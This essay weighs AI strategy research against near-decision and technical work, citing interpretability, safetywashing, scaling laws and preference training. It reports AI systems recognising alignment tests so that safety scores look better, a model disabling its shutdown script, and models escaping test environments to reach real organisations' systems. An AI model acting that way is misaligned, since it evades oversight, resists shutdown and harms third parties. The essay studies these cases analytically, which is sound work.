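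Nobody has measured the proposed curves, and the essay contains no data on the value of research at any level. Such data would be hard to collect, since the authors say it is difficult to trace consequences back to particular strategy projects even after they finish. It is also hard to tell where a field is on its curve, because an S-curve is shallow at both ends. Slow progress in strategy could mean that the field needs many more strategists to get through the early phase, or that it has passed the point where more would help.

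### Is strategy research exhausted?

Max, a commenter on the essay, thought it was closer to the second. He thought that very little useful strategy research could be done without tactics or data, and that effective altruists had already done most of it for existential risk. He believed many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but doubted that this kind of research could reliably find them. Given the resources institutes had spent, he would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years. He was more hopeful about strategy tied closely to practical questions, and about factual projects such as collecting better data on AI or interviewing US officials about their understanding of it. He said he held his overall view weakly.

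David Kristoffersson, one of the authors, accepted that strategy research needs some tactics and data, but thought much valuable work could be done with less. He added that deciding which data to gather is itself a strategic question, and that research of roughly this type had produced the idea of reducing existential risk. Max replied that they were making different predictions, and that the authors could prove him wrong by delivering valuable results within the next few years. The authors hoped to do so, but warned that foundational research might take longer.

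In terms of the worked example, they disagreed about *q*. Both thought the uncertainty was large, but Max doubted that desk research could produce verdicts reliable enough to improve on existing judgement.

Some later work supports him. Convergence Analysis' collection of crucial questions usefully lists the questions but leaves the answers to future work. In 2021, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* still called for disentanglement because nobody had formalised the key questions, which was Flynn's complaint four years earlier. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) listed 15 rival perspectives, including a placeholder for any he had missed. They ranged from backing one developer in the race to ensuring that nobody ever builds the technology, and he too reported a lack of strategic clarity. When a reader later observed that the series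 seemed to have stopped after its second post, Maas replied that he would continue it as a long report.

Maas responded to the uncertainty by favouring a portfolio of approaches. That makes sense when people are unsure which approach will help most, but less sense when they are unsure which will do harm. He noted that some of the perspectives imply that people should talk openly to policymakers about human-level AI, while versions of others imply that they should avoid the subject. A funder who supports both may be paying for work that partly cancels out.

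Other work counts against Max's view. From 2019 to 2021 Saif Khan wrote a series of papers on the supply chain for computer chips that ended in specific proposals for export controls, and in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. How much the papers contributed is hard to establish. *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) examined how developers could safely use models that might be working against them. If developers can do this, solving alignment completely is less urgent than it seemed, which is plausibly a crucial consideration. Khan's work relied heavily on details about chip factories, and *AI Control* relied heavily on details of experiments with language models.

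*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of work done mainly by argument. It argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments gradually, without a sudden AI takeover. If so, preventing a takeover isn't enough. But Paul Christiano had described a related possibility in early 2019, before Max made his prediction, and it isn't clear which decisions the paper has changed.

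So Max seems to have been mostly right that strategy research without data had little left to offer, but wrong if he meant strategy research in general. This judgement is based on a handful of prominent examples, and a systematic search might find useful results that attracted less attention.

Good strategy research also takes a lot of work. One grantmaker who has commissioned it uses the term "worldview investigations" for reports that try to give a quantitative best guess on a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard alignment will be. A set of these reports on AI timelines came to about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages. The grantmaker came to think single papers of under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, and learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work. Khan's series became convincing as strategy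 only around the eighth paper, about two years in.

A commenter objected that Khan's series showed the opposite, since he had published short papers that others could criticise before he combined them. The grantmaker conceded that small pieces can add up, but thought this rarely worked when different people wrote them, because authors don't write down much of what they understand. On either view, a funder who wants strategic answers should probably support the same person or team for several years rather than fund ten unrelated essays, which might cost as much without settling any question.

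### When moral philosophy changes what people do about AI

The case for strategy depends on values already being clear enough, and for many decisions they are. Utilitarians, Kantians and most religious believers all oppose releasing a model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen. Further argument about which of them is right won't change the safety test, so by the reasoning of the worked example it has no value for that decision. Rozendal and colleagues similarly note that people with different values can share a high-level goal.

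Philosophy matters more when plausible moral views recommend different actions, as they do on how fast to develop AI. Suppose that a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that advanced AI would otherwise prevent all deaths during those years, which is a very generous assumption. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. One per cent of the 8 billion people alive today is only 80 million, so someone who counts only present people should oppose the delay. But if a trillion future people also count, one per cent of them is 10 billion, and the delay looks well worth it. Further research on AI policy would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count.

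The moral status of AI systems could matter as much. Bostrom suggested that some processes inside an AI might count morally, and that there could be so many of them that their interests would outweigh everyone else's. A developer who believed this would have to reconsider how it trains, copies and deletes models. It is therefore doubtful that this case meets the essay's condition that further reflection is unlikely to change the goal. This consideration would be more significant than the mostly minor ones the essay expected moral philosophers to uncover.

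People can sometimes act before settling such questions. Bostrom describes an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems have morally important experiences could give that view a tenth of the seats. Its delegates might give up their votes on most matters in return for a cheap precaution, such as storing old models instead of deleting them. Further philosophical work would then matter mainly for expensive precautions, where a compromise is harder to find.

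People will have decided how fast to build advanced AI before a superintelligence exists to advise them, so they can't leave that question until later. There is a case for postponing much other philosophical work. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his view that a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would answer fundamental questions better than today's thinkers. Waiting for that help is reasonable for most of metaphysics, where nothing urgent depends on the answer.

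## Why might work close to decisions deserve more weight?

The value of a strategic study depends on how reliable its conclusions are, which people seldom find out. People who work close to decisions learn sooner whether they are right. Supporters of such work also argue that people already know more than they use, that others will make decisions before the strategy is settled, and that practical projects build skills and contacts even when nobody uses the results.

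### Finding mistakes sooner

Work close to decisions may deserve more weight because its mistakes are easier to find. A researcher who has built a monitor to catch an AI model lying can run it on conversations where she knows the model lied, and count the lies it misses. Someone drafting an incident-reporting rule can show it to the official who would enforce it, and may learn that the agency has no power to demand the records. But a strategist who predicts that rival governments will cut corners on safety may have to wait ten years to find out, and even then people may disagree about why the governments acted as they did.

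Quick feedback also lets researchers try more ideas. Suppose one research idea in ten is good. A researcher who needs six months to judge an idea can judge two in a year, which gives her a 19% chance of finding a good one (1 − 0.9²). If she needs only two weeks, she can judge 26, and her chance rises to 94% (1 − 0.9²⁶). Two weeks may be too short to recognise a good idea, but even if the quick test misses 80% of them, her chance is still 41%. In this model, the slower method gives better odds only if the quick test misses more than about nine good ideas in ten. But the model assumes that all good ideas are equally good, so it overstates the case for quick tests if the best ideas take longest to show promise.

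### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Feedback was central to a recent change of direction in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many people in the field had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks by recovering the algorithms inside them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this hope was "probably dead". That December, Nanda and his team explained their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

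The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including just reading what the model writes as it reasons. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

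Much of the argument comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, the tool behind *Scaling Monosemanticity*. These break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for safety. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected detectors built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good for discovering the unexpected, for example that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person, but the team decided that this didn't justify how much the field was investing in sparse autoencoders.

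Its main success story comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it. The rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. (The subtraction might itself have made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team doubted this but said that researchers need to check for it.)

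In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

These examples are good evidence that reconstruction scores were a poor guide, but weaker evidence for the whole approach, because one team chose them and nobody has compared similar groups working in the two ways. Lindsey's project also doesn't fit the recommended process very well. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.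 The team replied that his group can work with fewer guardrails because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

Pragmatism had become more common by the end of 2025 but was not dominant. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on it, while Wiblin estimated that the whole field had hundreds of people.

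### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), speaking for himself. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which may show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argued that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

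Gao agreed that a field needs feedback but thought that ambitious work already had it. Researchers can test whether the parts of a network that supposedly explain a behaviour are enough to produce it. In 2022 the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models that it trained to be easier to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which feedback to trust.

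A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because models absorb more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for partial answers, his programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also says it is unclear whether researchers can reach complete understanding, even of models designed to be interpretable.

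A 2026 response by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, *Position*, is more useful to someone choosing between projects. They argue that success on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will work elsewhere. In their example of a model that refuses harmful requests, a researcher may find that some internal pattern predicts refusal, which shows a correlation. If she changes the pattern and the model refuses more often, she has shown an effect on the prompts she tried. Neither result shows that the method will stop a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what each experiment can support, which pragmatic researchers could do without giving up proxy tasks.

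*A Pragmatic Vision* also drew a broader objection from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He argued in the comments that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working back from their effects, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Rohin Shah, who had advised the DeepMind team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo didn't deny that such methods might help, but he was unsure whether much of the work without a principled basis was good or bad on balance, and he thought relying on it meant relying on luck. This is again the problem of unknown signs, which faster feedback on a proxy task doesn't solve.

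Google DeepMind conceded that undirected exploration might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wanted some of the field to continue with it. It claimed only that the next researcher would probably do more good with a pragmatic project, since curiosity already attracts plenty of people to exploratory work. This claim about marginal value could become false if enough people followed the advice.

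### When the measure is misleading

People who want quick feedback may pick whatever is easy to measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get an excellent score on a test full of such admissions and still miss real strategic deception.

A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score, then compared this with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, were closely correlated with capability. Developers would have improved on those benchmarks just by building more capable models, so research aimed at raising the scores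 may have added little. Other benchmarks, such as some that measure resistance to deliberate attacks, were much less closely correlated with capability.

Later work has shown that better measures are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says in neutral conditions. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, got a perfect score on alignment tests partly because it recognised them, so the improvement was partly illusory. This is a worse problem than the one in *Safetywashing*. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 document describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

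The usual remedy is to check the test itself. A funder can ask whether a method still helps when capability stays the same, and whether someone could get the same score by cheating. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, doubts that this is enough, because once improving a score counts as progress, projects that only improve understanding may lose their funding. But proxy tasks can measure understanding too. In one experiment that the DeepMind team praised, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

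### Knowledge that nobody uses

New research does little good if decision-makers aren't using what they already have. Casper and Mindermann say that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practices.

Suppose a safeguard prevents 80% of one kind of incident wherever developers use it, but the developers who use it account for only a quarter of the risk. It then prevents 20% of those incidents overall. Research that made it 90% effective would raise this to 22.5%, and even a perfect version would only reach 25%. Persuading developers who account for another quarter of the risk to use the existing version would raise it to 40%.

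The Singapore statement carries some weight because its contributors included staff of the companies that would have had to use the methods. But the word "many" could mean a tenth of the incidents or most of them. Incidents that have already happened may also be easier to prevent than the disasters that worry people most. The statement also says that people can consistently get round the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, so better methods are still needed for those models.

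Low uptake is a stronger argument for policy development, advocacy and implementation than for applied technical work in general. If developers ignore a safeguard because it costs money, another paper demonstrating it will probably change less than a procurement rule or a change in who pays for the damage.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

More uptake could even be harmful if it removes a reason for caution. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow an AI system to be released until the problem appears solved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may allow a release while they remain unsolved. Dai concludes that solving legible problems does little to reduce existential risk, or even increases it, because it brings the release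 forward.

Suppose researchers will need three years to solve the legible problems and five to solve the illegible ones. The company releases its system after three years, two years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in two years, the release comes three years too early. If they instead convince the company that the illegible problems are real, it waits five years. This is why Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His examples, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, include the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

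Dai anticipated a reply from Paul Christiano, who has argued that work on current models can build the knowledge needed for harder problems later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be a step towards aligning systems that people can no longer judge directly. One commenter instead saw this technique as the central example of progress on a legible problem making illegible ones worse. Both views could be right, since a model that learns to get high ratings may become more useful and also better at hiding its faults.

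Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions to the problems they can see. The Singapore statement is some evidence that they don't. If existing methods could have prevented many incidents, developers were releasing systems despite problems somebody already knew how to fix. In that case, fixing a visible problem reduces harm without bringing the release forward. Leaders might still wait when they can see a risk of catastrophe, so the argument is more worrying for the largest risks than for everyday failures.

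Near-decision work can also make problems legible. Tests suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no misaligned behaviour until Lindsey's team intervened, after which Anthropic could see that it did. Another way to avoid Dai's problem is to work on what companies would otherwise neglect. A reader of Dai's post recalled that Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *AI Control*, chose projects by imagining a company that was already handling alignment as sensibly as it could and asking what technical research done now would improve its plan.

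### Decisions that won't wait

In the licensing law example, a government that waited for a study did better than one that acted at once, but a government can't wait if someone else sets the deadline. A study due in September can't inform a legislature that votes in June, and an adviser who stays silent until the strategy is clear leaves the drafting to people who may know less. Short timelines would make such deadlines more common. Some decisions also can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

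Advisers who are unsure whether a proposal will help can try to make it easier to reverse. Suppose the licensing law, which has a 60% chance of being good, requires a review after a tenth of its effects have occurred. The reviewers are right 80% of the time, and a law they reject has no further effects. A good law is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 on average, and a harmful one −10 − 0.2 × 90 = −28. The expected value is 0.6 × 82 − 0.4 × 28 = 38, compared with 20 without the review and 40 with a study beforehand.

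The review therefore achieves almost as much as waiting, but only if the government would repeal a bad law. Companies that have invested in meeting its requirements may lobby to keep it. Flynn's warning that laws are hard to reverse matters most in such cases, and an adviser who doubts that repeal is possible has a stronger reason to oppose the law or propose a smaller one. The adviser also has reason to check that the deadline is real, since people who want a law passed have an incentive to say that it can't wait.

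### What remains when nobody uses the product

Research can be worthwhile even if its conclusions never reach a decision-maker. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, contrasts two ways of valuing it. In the product model, funders pay for written answers to specific questions, much as they might fund COVID-19 research to get a vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from the expertise, contacts and credibility that the people involved gain, including the training junior researchers get and the chance to show what they can do. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from benefits other than the product.

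Dafoe's historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, anticipate the danger of an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including Soviet espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe inferred that experts need to have the trust of people with power and be ready to adapt their knowledge when decisions are being made.

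This is a reason to value research for more than its reports, but by itself it doesn't favour practical topics. Dafoe's example of worthwhile work is thinking about the international control of AI many years ahead, even though he expected any detailed plan to fail. Practical work has an advantage when researchers lack access to decision-makers. Someone who has spent six months drafting a rule with a ministry's lawyers knows whom to call when the next bill appears, which few people learn from writing about grand strategy. The 80% figure is also a personal estimate from 2020, when the field was new. As the field fills with trained people, the share of value that comes from training more of them should fall.

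Dafoe added that the best way to build a field may still be to aim for good research products. A funder who stopped caring whether the reports were correct would give credibility to people who hadn't earned it.

Researchers can also be given credibility on subjects where they haven't earned it. Nanda warned in 2025 that a good research record, including his own, is only weak evidence of good judgement about the big picture. Interpretability researchers can find out from an experiment that they were wrong. Some people do well with this kind of feedback but hold poor strategic opinions for years, because nothing forces them to change their minds.

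This weakens the case for letting applied researchers set the agenda. They are well placed to judge whether a method works, but choosing the goal that a proxy task should serve is a strategic judgement, and so is advising the next interpretability researcher to be pragmatic. Nanda's team has good evidence about sparse autoencoders, but its views on the field's priorities deserve less weight than its experimental results.

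### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The case for near-decision work is strongest when a decision is coming soon, most people agree on which outcome would be better, and researchers can check their work against that outcome. Keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data is a good example. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of child safety as comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A standard that several developers will follow is probably worth more here than another theory of the harm. The case is also fairly strong when action is easy to reverse, because mistakes do less damage and people can learn from them.

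The case for giving more weight to work close to decisions is much weaker when today's systems differ too much from the ones people are worried about. Google DeepMind's team thinks detecting deception will be extremely important in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. But it doesn't know what those models will look like, and it usually prefers to wait when the available proxy tasks are that poor. The case is weakest when people disagree about whether an action helps or harms, or when a visible problem is the only thing delaying the release of a system with hidden problems. Doing the practical work faster could then make the outcome worse.

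## How can detailed technical work matter as much as strategy?

Detailed technical work can matter as much as strategy, even when it is far from any decision, as the study of single neurons is. A measurement can settle a question on which a strategy depends. An invention can give strategists a new option. Detailed work can also find a small fault that could ruin an otherwise sound plan.

### Measuring what scale buys

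Around 2019, people disagreed about whether language models would keep improving if developers simply made them bigger, and the answer mattered for strategy. If progress mainly needed new ideas, it could come from any good laboratory at an unpredictable time. If it mainly needed computing power, the richest companies would probably lead, outsiders could forecast progress from budgets, and whoever controlled the supply of chips would have some control over AI. Legislators could also write rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

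Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss changes with scale. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* like this:

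*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.38, which means the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 9%. For 10 billion parameters, the loss is 1.99 and the probability is about 14%. Each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by about 5%.

The loss also followed power laws in the amount of data and in computing power. The exponent for computing power, used as efficiently as possible, was only 0.050, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). The returns diminish steeply, but a company could predict them before it spent the money. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

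Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and credits this recommendation with leading to large models such as GPT-3. That may overstate its influence, because many of the same people built GPT-3 and announced it only four months later. But GPT-3 was a good test of the law because it had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as any model in the original experiments. Its loss stayed close to the trend.

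Later in 2020 Ajeya Cotra used Kaplan and colleagues' results in a long report on when AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used estimates of the human brain's computing power to guess how large a model would have to be, and evidence about scaling to estimate how much data it would need. From these she calculated the computing power needed for training, then used trends in chip prices and spending to estimate when somebody could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later. She was much less certain about parts of the calculation that the scaling evidence didn't cover, such as how long a task the model would have to attempt before it got useful feedback.

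Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the computing power, the original rule was to make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text, while the new rule was to increase both tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, trained on more than four times as much text with about the same computing power. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Part of the original error may have come from a seemingly harmless choice. Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of their count because this made the trends cleaner. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argued in 2024 that this omission, in models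 as small as the ones Kaplan's team studied, explains much of the disagreement.

The more general finding, that loss falls predictably as computing power grows, has held up better. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with roughly 40 times that 10,000 estimate, on more than ten times as much text as the original rule would have recommended, and still got a better model.

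Forecasters can't infer a model's abilities directly from its loss, however. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. Since 2024 developers have also improved models a lot through further reinforcement learning after the initial training and by letting them reason for longer before they answer, neither of which the 2020 law covers.

The law was important for strategy, but it didn't necessarily make AI safer. People planning for advanced AI could use it, and so could developers trying to justify larger training runs. If it brought advanced AI several years closer, some strategists would consider that a serious harm.

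### Making human judgement affordable

In 2016 a strategist might have wanted AI systems to do what people want, but there was no practical way to train them to do that on complex tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by giving it rewards, and somebody has to specify what earns a reward. This is easy for a game with a score but much harder for scrambling an egg. If the reward is badly written, the agent may score highly without doing what its designer meant.

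Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices instead. Their method has three steps, which run at the same time and feed into each other:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns to get as much reward as it can. The rewards come from a second network, the reward model, which predicts what people would like.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare the clips.
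3. The researchers adjust the reward model so that it better predicts the choices people have made so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, the researchers change the reward model until its predictions fit those choices.

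Training took surprisingly little feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which there was no reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

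Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, and say they follow the same basic approach as two of them. Their contribution was to make that approach affordable for much harder tasks. They estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

They also found a weakness in an experiment where a program that knew the true score, instead of a person, compared clips taken only from the start of training. The agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by people. Its agents reached superhuman scores on two of nine games without seeing the score, but some still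 exploited mistakes in the reward model.

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models, asking people to choose between pieces of text instead of clips. A year later Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones in its training data. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way and released it that November. Other companies adopted similar methods.

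People still disagree about whether preference training helped safety or mainly made products sell. Critics point out that a model without it often continues a request instead of answering it, which makes the model a poor product. Preference training helped turn such a model into an assistant that millions of people wanted, and ChatGPT's success attracted investment and made rivals hurry. The training also rewards answers that seem good to the person judging them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

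Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay. He saw it as preparation for harder problems, and he thought its effect on the pace of AI was modest because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. The work also led to some direct improvements. On one test of truthfulness, Ouyang and colleagues' models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

It is hard to separate the method's effect on safety from its effect on the AI race, because a model that does what its user asks is both safer in ordinary use and easier to sell. The 2017 paper aimed both to reduce the risk of misaligned goals and to make reinforcement learning practical for real tasks. The size of both effects depends on how long somebody else would have taken to develop the method. If it would have taken only a few months, the research did little to speed up the race and deserves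 little credit for the improvements in safety. People on both sides sometimes apply this reasoning only to the effect they want to play down.

### An internet connection left open

During Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a single coding error made a sound method train a model to write what raters liked least. Someone had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. The raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the researchers were asleep while the training ran. By the time it finished, the model wrote almost nothing but sexually explicit text.

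In 2026 a more serious fault affected Anthropic's safety testing. Before releasing a model, the company has it attempt simulated break-ins to learn how much it could help a real attacker. The model runs without its usual safeguards so that the company can measure its underlying ability. This is sensible as long as the test environment is sealed off from the outside world.

That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in six of these runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the access.

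Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test environments, provided by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the information it had to retrieve. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

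In April, before anyone found the incidents, Anthropic had begun a large effort to improve its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It paused its cybersecurity tests while it made changes. Tests now have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each test. Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution, since a model that can't solve a task is more likely to look outside the test environment. An automated monitor stops a run and alerts a person if the model tries to leave that environment.

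One of the changes concerns a single sentence. Anthropic now wants instructions to tell a model not to access the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. The new wording still applies if somebody misconfigures the environment and leaves the model with access, whereas the old wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the simulation.

The configuration was only partly to blame. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also reported a fourth incident. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model usually carried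 on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The harm therefore required both an open connection and a model reckless enough to use it. Anthropic was investigating its own mistakes, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models and may reach different conclusions.

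### A test for narrow work

These cases suggest asking of any detailed project whether a different result would have changed a decision, opened an option or ruled out a plan.

If Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss stopped falling at 100 million parameters, OpenAI would have had little reason to train GPT-3 at 175 billion, and forecasters would have expected slower progress. If learning from preferences had needed a thousand times as many comparisons, each Atari game would have taken people about three working years, and probably nobody would have tried the method on chatbots. If someone had checked the connection before Anthropic's tests and found it open, the company could have closed it. That check would have been routine testing by the OECD's definition, so a research budget might not cover it, but finding out how to seal an environment against a model that is good at escaping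 is certainly research.

The three possibilities can be valued in the same units. In an earlier example, a funder could choose project A, worth 10 units, or project B, worth 7.5 on average. A perfect study of B was worth up to 5 units. Suppose she could instead pay for technical work with a 10% chance of making possible a project C, worth 70. If it succeeds, she gains 60 units by switching from A to C, so the work is worth 6 on average. Or suppose she has already committed to A, and there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault would make it do 40 units of harm. A is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. An inspection certain to find the fault in time to repair it would bring A's value back to 10, so the inspection is worth 5 units, as much as the perfect study.

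The best time to apply the test is before the work starts. The researcher lists the plausible results and writes down who would do what after each one. If the response is the same for every result, the project needs some other justification, such as training researchers. Only plausible results count, because almost any experiment could change a decision if its result were surprising enough. The test is harder to apply to work that creates new options than to work that measures something. A reviewer in 2017 could have seen that learning from preferences might help with goals that are hard to specify, but probably could not have foreseen that it would become a standard part of training a chatbot.

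### Most narrow studies

Most narrow studies probably fail the test on all three counts. Even a large effort by a strong team can disappoint, as Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders did. Within a successful paper, some experiments matter far more than others. If Kaplan and colleagues had found that the shape of a network had a large effect, engineers would have spent more time looking for good shapes, but few strategists would have needed to know.

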